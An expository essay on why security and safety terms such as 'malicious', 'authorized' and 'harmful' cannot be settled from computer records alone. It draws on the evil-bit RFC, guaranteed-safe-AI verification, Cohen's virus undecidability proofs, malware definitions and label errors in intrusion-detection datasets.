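# Malicious, authorized and harmful: safety terms that computer records do not settle

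## Why having every input as data does not settle what is safe

Computer security, hacking law and AI companies' rules for their products all depend on a few ordinary words. Antivirus programs block malicious files, statutes punish people who enter a computer without authorization, and AI companies forbid harmful requests. Software enforces much of this using exact data, such as the bytes of a file, the fields of a log entry or the text of a request. Some researchers also want to prove mathematically that a piece of software or an AI system keeps within such rules. But these words refer to what people intend, what they have permitted and what is good or bad for them, so somebody has to define the words in exact terms before any proof can start.

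A company server adds a line to its log whenever somebody signs in. On Monday an employee signs in from her desk, and the log records her account name, her computer's network address, the time (9:02) and that the password was correct. On Tuesday she is at home sick, and a colleague who once watched her type the password signs in at her desk at the same time. The log gains the same line except for the date. Both lines are accurate and complete for a sign-in log, but they cannot show which sign-in used a stolen password, because the server did not record who was at the keyboard or whether she had let him use her account.

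A predicate is a condition that is true or false of a thing. A program can test the predicate "has at least twelve characters" by counting the characters in a password, but it cannot test the predicate "was authorized" by counting anything in a login. Login records belong to what one can call a symbolic domain, a field of activity whose inputs are already discrete data, such as network packets, program code or log records. A self-driving car, by contrast, has to infer from camera images whether the shape ahead is a child or a plastic bag. Reading "password correct" in a log takes no such inference, so everyone reads the same record. Whether the login was authorized is still a judgment-laden question, meaning that the answer depends on someone's intent, permission or interests, and a person or an institution has to decide it.

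The difference matters most when someone tries to write a specification, a precise statement of what a system must or must not do that people can check the system against. "No session opens unless the password matches" is a specification, but "No session opens unless the login is authorized" is not one until someone says which facts make a login authorized.

### A bit for evil intent

*The Security Flag in the IPv4 Header* (Bellovin, 2003) is an April Fools' joke about this problem. It is number 3514 in the Requests for Comments, the series in which the internet's engineers publish their standards. Data crosses the internet in packets, each with a header that holds the sender's and receiver's addresses and other information for handling the packet. In version 4 of the internet protocol, one bit of the header was unused. Bellovin notes that firewalls often have trouble telling packets with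 malicious intent from packets that are merely unusual, and proposes that senders with evil intent set this bit to 1 and everyone else leave it at 0. Attack programs must mark their packets, and firewalls must drop every incoming packet marked 1 and let through every packet marked 0.

One clause of Bellovin's parody covers scanning, in which a computer probes others to see how they respond. A scan for benign research must leave the bit at 0. If the scanning is innocent in itself "but the ultimate intent is evil", and the target has a system for detecting intruders, the sender should set the bit to 1. The two scans could consist of the same packets, sent in the same order. Bellovin also declares it axiomatic that all attackers are outside the firewall, so computers inside must never set the bit. Under that rule, the colleague at the employee's desk counts as harmless. Bellovin notes under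 "Security Considerations", a standard heading in such documents, that everything depends on the bit being set properly.

According to Wikipedia's *Evil bit*, the operating system FreeBSD gained support for the bit, also as a joke, and the name has come to stand for simple technical fixes to human problems that work only if the wrongdoers cooperate. An engineer could prove that a firewall drops every possible packet with the bit set to 1. The proof would be correct but would protect nobody, because the sender is the one who knows what a packet is for, and a malicious sender has a reason to lie about it.

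### Guaranteed safe AI, and why software looks like its easiest ground

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a research programme, called guaranteed safe AI, that aims for proofs about AI systems. It argues that testers can find failures, but when they find none they may have missed some, and that this uncertainty matters more the more capable a system is. Its seventeen authors, who include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want developers of dangerous systems to supply a quantitative guarantee instead of relying on tests.

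Such a guarantee has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that checks whether the system meets the specification, given the world model, and produces a certificate that others can audit. In the formal version, a policy π is the system's rule for choosing actions. The world model *m* takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because the modellers may not know which distribution is right. The specification ψ gives each pair of policy and world model a number ψ(π, *m*) between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the system never enters a forbidden state. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls within a permissible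 range. The authors add that, ideally, the public would decide the acceptable level of risk by deliberating together.

Suppose an AI system has rewritten the company's login server. The world model describes the network, including an attacker who can send the server any bytes. The specification is the rule about passwords above. The verifier checks a proof that the new code obeys the rule for every possible input, whereas a tester would have tried some thousands of inputs.

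The proof holds only relative to the world model and the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues show how to adjust for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over *n* steps will hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With ε at 0.001 and *n* at 1,000, that lower bound is about 37 percent, so the guarantee can be weak over long horizons. This adjustment does not cover a specification that leaves something out. Even if the model is perfect and the proof correct, the system may then be certain to do something nobody wanted.

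Software and security look like the easiest areas for this approach, mainly because nothing has to be perceived. One of the paper's examples is a household robot, whose world model has to cover the layouts of people's homes and the robot's own physical limits. Another is translating a program from C, an old programming language in which memory errors are common, to the safer language Rust. That task's world model needs only a list of constraints on the program's inputs and a statement of what an attacker can and cannot do. The specification requires the new program to do what the old one did and to be free of specified kinds of security hole. The paper acknowledges that "do what the old one did" can be hard to define when the two programs have very different structures, but this is an ordinary programming difficulty. Among the tasks that need no complex specification, the paper lists "machines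 provably impossible to login to without correct credentials".

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has funded work based on the same reasoning. Its Safeguarded AI programme, directed by Dalrymple, began with software that controls physical systems. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said the programme was widening to include the verification of software and hardware because AI was advancing faster than he had expected, the programme needed to have an effect sooner, and feedback comes much faster in information technology. A £20 million call for proposals followed in May 2026.

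That call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), makes the best short case for applying formal proof to software. It concerns "pure cyber", meaning operations that consist of sending bits through wires. An attacker wins by finding an input that drives the code into a state its designers did not intend. If the designers can state every permitted behaviour and prove that the code never strays from it, "there is nothing left for the attacker to find". There is some evidence that this works outside the laboratory. In HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, formally verified software withstood expert attackers on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. The labour required has held the method back. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system core of 9,300 lines, took about 27 person-years. ARIA expects AI to reduce this labour, and cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications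 on which off-the-shelf language models produced verified programs for 82 percent of the tasks in one verification language but only 27 percent in another. Nobody needs to trust the model that finds a proof, since a small checking program can confirm every step.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, recommends formal verification for the infrastructure around AI systems but acknowledges that it cannot eliminate all risks. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that formal verification provides a 100 percent guarantee under specified assumptions, but that current methods could not yet give strong assurance about how the most advanced models behave.

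ARIA sketches a specification for SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to remote machines. Under it, the server opens a session only after a valid authentication for "an authorised principal", meaning a user or key that the server has been told to accept. A proof that the server meets this specification would not have prevented Tuesday's login, because the colleague had the correct password and the account was on the list. The wording of Dalrymple and colleagues has the same limit, since it rules out access without correct credentials but does not cover who is using them.

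ARIA's definition of pure cyber leaves out social engineering (tricking people into giving up access), misconfigured systems and tampering with suppliers, and it puts pure cyber at 30 to 40 percent of the total cost of cyberattacks. On that estimate, most of the damage comes from attacks that the proofs would not prevent. Another of its example projects would control which devices in a private network can reach one another. That project treats the issuing of identities as a "trusted input", meaning that somebody else must already have given the right key to the right person. The proofs are still valuable, because a single flaw in login software can open millions of machines at once, whereas a thief at a desk gets one account. ARIA values a robust defence against pure cyber attacks at a trillion pounds a year or more. But the proofs do change where the remaining risk lies. In *Safeguarded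 AI*, the programme's revised thesis, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them as machines take over the proving. People will have to read and judge these, including the choices they contain about matters such as how much risk is acceptable.

"Harm" is the broadest of these terms, and Dalrymple and colleagues call it "a vague predicate", meaning that in some borderline cases people dispute whether anybody has been harmed. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. They discuss several ways of coping, such as measurable stand-ins for harm, but don't claim that any of them removes the difficulty. In a later mathematical paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) treat harm as a variable that is either 1 or 0 and derive upper limits on the probability that it is 1. They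 assume that somebody has already specified what counts as harm, possibly in ordinary language, and they treat any remaining ambiguity as another uncertainty to include in the probabilities. That seems right when the doubt is about what one person meant, but it is much less clear what event the probability would describe when two people mean different things.

### Three obstacles between a record and a verdict

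Vagueness is one of at least three things that can stop a program from deciding whether a file is malicious or a login authorized. People who argue about the limits of formal proof often have different ones in mind.

Some properties are precisely defined but cannot be computed. For example, whether a program will ever delete the user's address book is a clear question, and the program's code determines the answer. Yet it follows from Alan Turing's work in the 1930s that no single procedure can answer it correctly for every possible program. Engineers can still prove such properties for particular programs, and a checker can reject any program it cannot settle, though it will then reject some harmless ones. Similar limits apply to verifiers of AI systems. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives one for any sound verifier whose proofs a computer could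 list one by one. It traces this limit, which faster computers would not remove, to individual cases that contain more information than the verifier's formal system can capture.

In the two logins, the obstacle is different because the deciding fact is not in the record. Anyone in the office on Tuesday could have answered the question. A faster computer or a cleverer proof would not help, but recording more might. If the server had asked for a fingerprint, the colleague would have failed. But each added field raises the question behind Bellovin's joke of who fills it in and whether that person can be relied on. A fingerprint reader is hard to fool, but the answer in a box marked "reason for access" depends on the honesty of whoever types it. Some facts also lie in the future or in somebody's head, as with the scan whose ultimate intent is evil, and it is hard to say what field would capture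 them.

People can have all the facts and still disagree about the standard. An employer installs a program on company laptops that records every keystroke. The staff know about it, the contract mentions it, and everybody has read the source code. The employer calls it a precaution against leaks, while some of the staff call it spyware and say it harms them. More logs will not settle this, because the two sides agree about everything the logs could contain. A formal definition will not settle it either. In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues define an event as harming someone if it causes an outcome worse than a "default" level of well-being and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. Whether the keystroke recorder harms a typist then depends on whether the default is an office without monitoring or one where monitoring is normal, and the definition takes the default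 as given. The definition helps locate the disagreement quite precisely, but a court, a regulator, a works council, the two parties in a contract, or someone else with the standing to choose the default has to settle it.

These problems therefore need different remedies. If a property is uncomputable, one can ask a narrower question or accept a checker that sometimes refuses things it should allow. If a fact is missing, one needs a better record or a person to ask. If people dispute the standard, they need a decision that has some authority over those it binds. Problems arise when people apply the wrong remedy, for instance by collecting more data to settle a dispute about the standard.

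A single login can raise more than one of these problems. Suppose that on Tuesday the employee had phoned her colleague from bed, given him the password and asked him to send a client a file. The log line would again be the same, so the missing fact has to come from elsewhere. She confirms the call, and a corridor camera shows him at her desk. Everyone now knows who signed in, why, and with whose consent. The company's handbook forbids sharing passwords, but her manager has done it himself for years, and the client needed the file that morning. Whether the login was authorized depends on whether she had the right to give permission, and the company's lawyer and her manager could reasonably disagree about that.

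## Computer viruses: a precise definition that leaves out malice

Computer scientists have had an exact definition of a virus for four decades, although no exact definition of an authorized login satisfies everyone. Fred Cohen wrote what he called the first virus in November 1983, as a graduate student at the University of Southern California, and his teacher Leonard Adleman suggested the name. Cohen's *Computer Viruses* (1987) defines a virus as a program that can change other programs to include a "possibly evolved copy of itself".

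Cohen's sample program, V, searches for a program file that does not begin with the line 1234567. It puts its own code, which does begin with that line, at the front of the file. If some condition holds, such as a date having passed, it then does damage. Finally it runs the original program, so the user notices only a slight delay. In his listing, the damage routine contains only the words "whatever damage is desired". V would still be a virus if the routine were empty, because the definition concerns copying, not the author's purpose or the owner's wishes.

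### A program that does the opposite

Suppose a company claims to have a perfect virus detector, D, that can examine any program's code and will always finish and correctly answer "virus" or "not a virus". Cohen refutes the claim by describing a program called CV, for "contradictory virus". When CV starts, it runs D on CV's own code. If D answers "virus", CV infects nothing and goes on to run the ordinary program that follows it. If D answers "not a virus", CV copies itself into another program.

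Whichever answer D gives about CV is wrong. If D labels CV a virus, CV never infects anything, so it is not a virus. If D classifies CV as not a virus, CV infects a file, so it is one. The argument doesn't depend on how D works, so it applies to every detector anyone could build. The company could add a special rule for CV, but that would make a new detector, D2, and Cohen could write a new program that makes D2 wrong in the same way.

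*On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) reaches the same conclusion without CV, which may seem contrived because ordinary viruses do not carry a detector. The proof starts with any program P and redirects everything it writes to temporary copies of files, which the computer then discards, so P can no longer infect anything. It then adds a step at the end that infects a real file. The combined program infects a file only if P finishes, so a perfect virus detector would reveal, for every P, whether P finishes. This is the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can always solve.

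Cohen also showed that no procedure can always tell whether two programs are versions of the same virus, a question that *Metamorphism* (2026) calls the viral evolution problem. His proof uses two programs that both run the proposed procedure on the pair. If the answer is "equivalent", one prints 1 and the other 0. If the answer is "different", neither prints anything, so they behave alike. The result matters in practice because attackers can alter a virus with every copy, for example by inserting useless instructions.

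Both results fit a general theorem that H. G. Rice published in 1953. It states that if some programs have a given property and others lack it, and the property concerns what programs do, then no single procedure can examine an arbitrary program and always tell correctly whether it has the property. This is true even of very simple properties. The *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) use the example of a program that takes a number and adds one to it. No procedure can recognize all such programs and only those. The theorem does not cover properties of the code as text, some of which are easy to check, such as whether a file begins with 1234567.

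The only obstacle here is uncomputability. Whether a program infects others is a clear question, and the code and the machine that runs it determine the answer, so there is no need to ask about permission or purpose.

Rice's theorem, however, applies only to a property that has already been defined. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) cites Cohen for the claim that no algorithm can detect malware in general, but Cohen's proof is about programs that copy themselves. It extends to malware only if malware is defined as a kind of program behaviour, which may not be possible. According to the textbook *Computer Security and the Internet*, whether something is malware depends on context as well as on what the program does. One of its examples is an SSH server, which an administrator installs to maintain a machine from home and an intruder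 installs to get back in later. If the same program is malware in one case and a tool in the other, being malware is not a property of the program, and Rice's theorem does not apply to it.

### Useful viruses and malware that does not spread

Cohen knew that a program could meet his definition without being harmful, and he gave the example of a compression virus. It searches for an uninfected program, asks the user for permission, compresses the program and attaches itself to the front. When someone runs the result, the virus unpacks the program into a temporary file and starts it. Cohen estimated that such a virus could save more than half the space that programs occupied on an average system, though each program would take longer to start. He also called a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) a "legitimate virus" if it compiles a new version of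 itself. *Computer Virus* (Zandi, 2014) reports that decades later he was still defending "benevolent viruses", such as ones that spread through a system deleting old files and checking for errors.

Cohen's experiments are a harder case. In five trials on a Unix system, his virus gave him complete control in under an hour each time, and once in under five minutes. The administrators had agreed to the trials, and Cohen had built the virus to report its progress and do no damage. When they saw the results, they banned further experiments. After the ban, running the same program on the same machine would have been an intrusion.

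The definition also leaves out much harmful software. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, can arrive as an email attachment and never copy itself into another program. Kopriva (2024), in *Computer viruses are celebrating their 40th birthday (well, 54th, really)*, notes that people still call any malicious code a "virus", although viruses in Cohen's sense have almost died out. He thinks the last one to spread in the wild was probably KBOT, which analysts described in 2020. A perfect detector for Cohen's property, if one could exist, would therefore miss most of today's malware and flag some compilers.

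In another experiment, in 1984, Cohen tested a virus on a Univac 1108 whose protection followed the Bell-LaPadula model, a formal policy for military secrets. The model stops people from reading information above their clearance and from passing secrets down to lower levels. The virus moved from a lower security level to a higher one without exploiting a flaw, because the model permits information to move upward. A proof that the computer obeyed the model would have been correct, but it would not have stopped the virus. Cohen argued more generally that provably correct protection depends on a policy suited to the attack.

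### Malware as whatever makes correct software incorrect

Desnos, Erra and Filiol (2010), in *Processor-Dependent Malware... and codes*, use a formal model in which a virus does one of three things each time it runs. It carries out its payload if a trigger condition holds, infects another program if an infection condition holds, and otherwise behaves like the program it is attached to. The payload can be any computable function, so it need not be harmful. The researchers remark that, without the copying, the model extends to any program, which makes it useful for studying how malware works but not for telling malware from other software.

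*A General Definition of Malware* (Kramer, 2010), which Kramer presents as joint work with Julian Bradfield, is a more ambitious attempt that drops malice altogether. Kramer argues that people generally cannot observe intentions directly, so it is hard to tell a careless young hacker from a malicious one, and that users care about a program's effect, not the motive behind it. He therefore treats malware as harmful software, and harm as causing software to behave differently from how it was intended to behave.

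Let correct(*s*) mean that the software system *s* does what it is supposed to do, and let *s*(*s′*) be what *s′* becomes after *s* has acted on it. Then:

*s* damages *s′* if and only if correct(*s′*) and not correct(*s*(*s′*)).

A program that makes a payroll system miscalculate wages damages it, because the payroll system was correct before and is incorrect afterwards. Kramer adds a clause for damage that happens indirectly, through other programs. But damage alone cannot define malware, because a program that removes viruses damages the viruses. The full definition is:

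mal(*s*) if and only if there is some *s′* such that *s* damages *s′* and, for every *s″* that *s′* damages, mal(*s″*).

Software is malware if it damages a program that either damages nothing or damages only malware. If a payroll system damages nothing, any software that damages it is malware. A virus remover that damages only viruses is not malware, because those viruses damage harmless programs and so are malware themselves.

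The definition looks circular because "mal" appears on both sides. Kramer resolves this with a fixed point, a standard device in logic. The procedure starts with a list of all systems, counting each as malware, and removes those that damage nothing. It then removes systems that damage only systems that each damage something already removed, and repeats this step until no more can be removed. Kramer justifies starting from a full list as better safe than sorry. For example, if two rival security programs disable each other and otherwise attack only viruses, neither can be removed before the other, so both remain malware. If the list instead started empty and systems were added as they qualified, neither program would ever be added.

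The more important choice is what counts as "correct". Kramer describes this predicate as a "plug-in", meaning that the definition works with whatever notion of correctness the user supplies. In his example, a program that sorts a list of numbers is correct if, at the end, no number is larger than one that comes after it. He then asks whether this condition is strong enough. It is not, because a program that replaces every number with zero also meets it. If an attacker altered the sorting program to erase data in this way, the program would still be "correct" and the attack would not count as damage. A better specification would also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, but someone has to notice that this requirement is missing.

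Everybody would accept the correction for a sorting program, but the employer's keystroke recorder is harder to classify. If the specification for the company's laptops requires only that the word processor store what people type, the recorder damages nothing. If it also requires that no other program read what they type, the recorder is malware. Both specifications are exact, but the employer and the staff would choose different ones. Kramer's definition leaves out the attacker's intention but depends on the intention of whoever writes the specification. This is an improvement, because people can write a specification down and argue about it, whereas attackers don't usually explain their intentions. But the definition doesn't settle who has the right to write the specification.

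### What the impossibility proofs still allow

People who build detectors can reasonably reply to Cohen and Rice that a problem can be undecidable in general and still be manageable in practice. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) notes that Rice's theorem does not rule out deciding particular cases. Cohen made the same point about his own result, since any particular virus is detectable. A scanner can stop V by refusing to run files that begin with 1234567. The attacker can then change the line to 123456, and the defender can update the scanner. In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, an early version of his text on detection, Cohen (1984) compares this contest to an old western saying that every horse can be ridden and every rider thrown.

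Evans also explains that the proofs exclude only a detector that is right about every program, so one that is right about nearly all of them remains possible. Its makers can trade false positives (alarms about harmless programs) against false negatives (viruses it misses). He adds that real computers have finite memory, so in principle one could run a program until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state. This does not help much, because even 16 kilobytes of memory can be in 2 to the power of 131,072 states, a number with more than 39,000 digits (Evans puts it at 81 digits, apparently by mistake).

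The most useful option is to restrict programs instead of predicting what they will do. A system can watch a program as it runs and block it when it tries to write to another program's file. Evans sees no theoretical reason why such behavioural detectors could not be perfect. But a compiler also writes program files, and the system must let it do so. Cohen had already noted that viruses use computer services that also have legitimate uses, so detecting viruses by their behaviour means deciding which uses are legitimate. He suggested settling for a measurable proxy, such as whether the activity is rare in normal use, but warned that an attacker who knew the threshold could stay below it.

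These replies deal with uncomputability, and they are convincing for Cohen's property. For malice, they assume a definition that nobody has yet supplied. Measuring a detector's error rate means comparing its answers with the right ones. With Cohen's property, researchers can often find the right answer by running a program on an isolated machine and seeing whether it copies itself. With malice, somebody must first decide which programs are malicious, and in practice antivirus firms do much of that work. Evans gives the example of a program that replaces the advertisements on web pages. It could be malware, an ad blocker that the owner wanted, or a trade-off that the user knowingly accepted in return for something else. He concludes that the challenge is to define malicious behaviour precisely enough to stop it without also stopping useful programs.

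### How researchers define malware now

Most recent definitions of malware still include intent, which Kramer left out. *RawMal-TF* (2025), a collection of malware samples for training detectors, defines malware as software intentionally created to perform "unauthorized or harmful actions". That definition combines intent, permission and interests. The American standards agency NIST, quoted in the article *What is Malware?*, defines it as a program covertly inserted into another "with the intent to destroy data" or otherwise compromise the victim's system. Molade, Ormrod and colleagues (2025), who systematically review malware classifications in *SoK*, also describe malware in terms of an intention to exploit or disrupt, and acknowledge that definitions vary. None of these definitions is the kind of specification a verifier needs, and none was written to be one.

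*From Signals to Behaviors* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious Android apps, comes closer to something a program could test. For each thing an app does, the method records the behaviour, the code that shows it and the context. The context covers whether the user is aware of the behaviour and whether it fits the functions that the app openly offers. The method infers awareness from whether the app triggers and discloses the behaviour through its interface or runs it silently in the background. A messaging app that uploads the user's contacts after showing a button for it would look benign, while a torch app that did so silently would look malicious.

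This is a sensible way to catch deception, and it doesn't require knowing what the developer intended. But both parts are proxies. A user may tap through a notice without reading it, and an app can openly offer a function that harms people. The employer's keystroke recorder would pass both parts if it displayed a notice on the screen, because the staff know about it and it does what it claims to do. They object to the employer recording their keystrokes at all.

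*MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) has a similar problem with software for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. It sorts 182,699 records of "skills", packages of instructions and code that add to what an agent can do, by what each record's source claims about intent. Of these, 142,490 are benign, 8,779 are malicious and 1,451 are vulnerable, meaning that the skill has a weakness but the source gives too little evidence that it was deliberate. Another 139 could help people do harm without being intentionally malicious themselves, and the remaining 29,840 are uncertain. Closer study of the code would probably settle some of the uncertain cases, but not one in which two developers had published the same flawed skill, one by mistake and the other on purpose.

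## Intrusion detection: how traffic and alerts come to be called malicious

People who monitor a network usually have less information than researchers who classify software as malicious or benign, who can at least read the code. That information may include which machines connected, when, for how long and how much data they exchanged. A network intrusion detection system is a program that monitors this traffic for signs of attack. Many such systems use machine learning, in which developers train a model on past traffic to sort new traffic into classes. Every training record needs a label, which is the class, such as benign or malicious, that a person or a rule has assigned to it. Developers call the labels they treat as correct the ground truth.

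### A timetable as ground truth

Much of the research relies on CIC-IDS2017, a collection of labelled traffic from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity. The collection covers 40 hours over five days, according to the survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025). The institute set up one network for victims and another for attackers. Software agents imitated ordinary users browsing, sending email and transferring files. From the second day, the researchers also attacked the victims' machines on a schedule. They guessed passwords, tried to overwhelm a web server, and ran a botnet, a group of infected computers that take orders from a controller. *cic ids2017*, a description of the dataset by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, explains that each record in the processed data is labelled either "benign" or with the type of attack it came from.

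A program called CICFlowMeter turned the packets into more than 2.8 million flows. A flow summarizes one connection between two machines in about 80 measurements, such as its duration and its number of packets. The institute labelled each flow by its addresses and its time. It labelled a flow as password guessing if the flow ran between an attacker's machine and a victim's machine while the researchers were scheduled to guess passwords. It labelled flows that matched no attack in the timetable as benign. Nobody checked whether a particular flow contained a guess, so "malicious" in this dataset means only that a flow ran to or from the attacker's machine during a scheduled attack.

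This method takes little effort, and it usually gives the expected answer because people who stage an attack know when they staged it. It also avoids questions about intent and permission. Strictly speaking, everyone in the dataset had permission, since the institute ran both networks. Outside the laboratory, attackers do not announce when they will attack, so this method cannot be used to label their traffic.

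### Clerical errors and judgments

Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, checked the labels against the raw packets and the source code of CICFlowMeter. Some of the problems they found were clerical, meaning that anyone with the packets and the internet standards would agree on the correction. In TCP, the protocol behind most connections, a connection ends only after each side has sent a packet marked FIN to show that it has finished sending. CICFlowMeter closed the flow at the first FIN. The remaining packets, usually two, became a separate flow with the same label. These extra flows made up 25.9 percent of the dataset, and those that followed an attack were counted as further attacks.

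Other clerical errors affected the labels directly. CICFlowMeter sometimes swapped the source and destination of a flow, so some attacks were labeled benign. The published attack times were also imprecise, and Engelen and colleagues had to adjust them to reproduce the labels.

After these repairs, more careful processing could not settle whether some flows should count as attacks. Many flows ran between the right machines at the right time, but the attacker sent no data in them. Some were requests to a web server that earlier requests had already brought down. Others came from infected machines that tried to reach the botnet's controller, which refused about two out of three of these connections. Engelen and colleagues decided that such flows were not attacks and gave them new labels such as "Bot - Attempted" in order "to decouple intent from effect".

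They then measured how the changes affected a detector by training a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on three quarters of the flows and testing it on the rest. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flows assigned to a class that belonged there with the share of flows in that class that the detector found. A perfect score is 1.

| Class | Flows in the original | Flows after the TCP repair | Flows after removing attempts | F1, original | F1, final |
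|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing on a website | 1,507 | 1,365 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting (planting code in a web page) | 652 | 679 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Botnet | 1,956 | 2,208 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Slow requests that tie up a server | 5,499 | 5,109 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Port scan | 158,842 | 159,023 | 159,023 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Overall accuracy was 0.99 for every version, so a researcher who looked only at that number would have seen no difference. The attempts are a small part of the data. The attack classes lost 9,103 flows in total, about 2 percent of the flows labeled as attacks after the TCP repair. (The published table gives 447,362, apparently by mistake, since the benign flows fell by exactly that number in the earlier step.) But the attempts made up most of several small classes. In the original data, the model had learned to find failed connections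 instead of botnet traffic, because it recognized botnet flows partly by a packet that signals a refused connection.

Part of the improvement comes from a change in labeling. In these tests, Engelen and colleagues counted every attempt as benign, which moved many of the confusing flows out of the malicious class. This makes sense for a detector that examines each flow separately, because an empty connection contains nothing that marks it as part of an attack. The person responsible for the network might still want to know about these attempts, because an office computer that tries to contact a botnet's controller is infected even if the controller refuses the connection.

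The new rule still depends on the timetable. Engelen and colleagues exempted port scans, in which a computer tries many ports on another machine to see which are open, because a scan can succeed without sending any data. An empty connection is therefore labeled an attack if the timetable lists a port scan at that hour, but an attempt if it lists password guessing. DoS Hulk is a tool meant to exhaust a web server by keeping connections open. The version in the dataset asked the server to close each connection, and Engelen and colleagues concluded that it could not work. Its 158,469 flows kept the attack label because they contained data. Under a rule based on effect, they would be labeled attempts too.

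### The corrected versions in 2026

Later work found more errors. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) examined CIC-IDS2017 and its larger successor and reported faults in how the institute had staged the attacks and computed the measurements, and in the documentation and labels. Liu and colleagues released regenerated data, and *CNS2022 Code* contains the program that assigns the labels, so anyone can read the labelling rule. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 Dataset and the Significant Differences in Detection Performances It Makes* (Lanvin, Gimenez and colleagues, 2023) reported duplicated packets, packets in the wrong order, and attacks that the institute had carried out but not labelled. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) compared five versions of the dataset and reported port scans that had gone unnoticed in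 the original and the 2021 correction but appear in the version by Lanvin and colleagues.

Several teams have reduced the clerical errors over about five years. As a result, the name CIC-IDS2017 no longer identifies a single set of labels. *Network Intrusion Datasets* lists an "improved" version and another called LYCOS-IDS2017, which a different team produced with its own replacement for CICFlowMeter. Two detectors with scores "on CIC-IDS2017" may therefore have been scored against different labels.

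The dataset remains one of the most used in the field, according to *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), which starts from a corrected release and removes exact duplicates and "label-conflicting flows", which normally means flows with the same measurements but different labels. About 1.7 million flows remain, of which 104 are attacks on websites. Each test includes 32 of those, so one misclassified flow changes the detection rate for that class by about three percentage points.

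Removing the conflicting flows is reasonable if the aim is to compare detectors, because a detector that uses only the measurements must classify two identical flows the same way and will be wrong about one of them. But like the two sign-ins with the same log line, these flows are cases that the record does not settle. Deleting them leaves the test without cases that still occur on a working network.

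### What one site allows and another forbids

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson gave the classic account of this difficulty in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They asked why machine learning had succeeded in areas such as recommending products while few organizations used it to detect intrusions. Some of their reasons are practical. A bad recommendation does little harm, whereas a false alarm wastes an analyst's time and a missed attack can do far more damage. The reason most relevant to the word "malicious" is what they call the semantic gap. An anomaly detector finds traffic that differs from its training data, but a network operator needs to know whether the unusual traffic is an attack or just something nobody had done before.

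Closing that gap requires knowledge of the site. Sommer and Paxson point out that a university may accept activity that a company bans, and that departments within an organization may have different rules. The rules are also often vague. A site may tolerate file sharing as long as the files are appropriate and the volume is modest, but no packet field records whether a file is appropriate.

Sommer and Paxson do not rule out that a detector can learn local rules from a site's own traffic, but they want researchers to demonstrate this instead of assuming it. Apart from the difficulty of training, there is reason for doubt because local traffic is evidence of what people do at a site, which is not always what the site permits. If half the staff at a company share passwords, shared passwords are normal traffic, and a model trained on that traffic would have no basis for flagging them.

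### A research centre's 115 million alerts

Most sizeable organizations have a security operations centre, a team that monitors their systems and responds to attacks. Much of its work is reading alerts, which a monitoring program produces when activity matches a rule. Kokulu and colleagues interviewed 18 members of such centres, who complained about the number of alerts but, surprisingly, not about false ones. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) explained this after surveying 20 practitioners and interviewing 21. They found that most of what people call false positives are benign triggers, meaning alerts that correctly match their rule but have a legitimate explanation in that organization.

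Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, counted how often this happens. They worked with the nine-person security team of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, whose network has more than 17,000 active users and is partly open to researchers around the world. Between April 2018 and July 2022, with a gap of a few months, the centre's monitoring program, Zeek, produced 115,617,526 alerts. It averaged about 134,000 alerts a day until August 2020 and about 24,000 a day from December 2020, after the team had improved its rules and added a system that automatically blocks some addresses.

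The researchers defined four terms and then sorted the 14.4 million alerts of the later period. Each category depended on a different source of judgment.

| Category | Definition | Who or what applied it | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| True attack | The attacker compromised the system or caused damage | The centre's analysts, in written investigation reports | 0.01% |
| Attack attempt | The attacker tried and failed | The automatic blocker, minus the cases that people recognized as benign | 27.37% |
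| Benign trigger | The rule matched correctly, but the activity had a business justification | Two of the centre's analysts together with the researchers | 48.91% |
| False positive | The system wrongly took harmless activity for an attack | Nobody counted these separately | none given |
| Unknown | The cause could not be established | | 23.72% |

True attacks accounted for 1,114 alerts. Their rarity alone would make them hard to find. If 100 of a million events are attacks, and a detector catches 99 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the other events, it will raise 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so about 99 percent of its alarms will be false. This calculation assumes that everybody agrees which events are attacks. Benign triggers are a separate problem, because even a detector that read every packet correctly would produce them.

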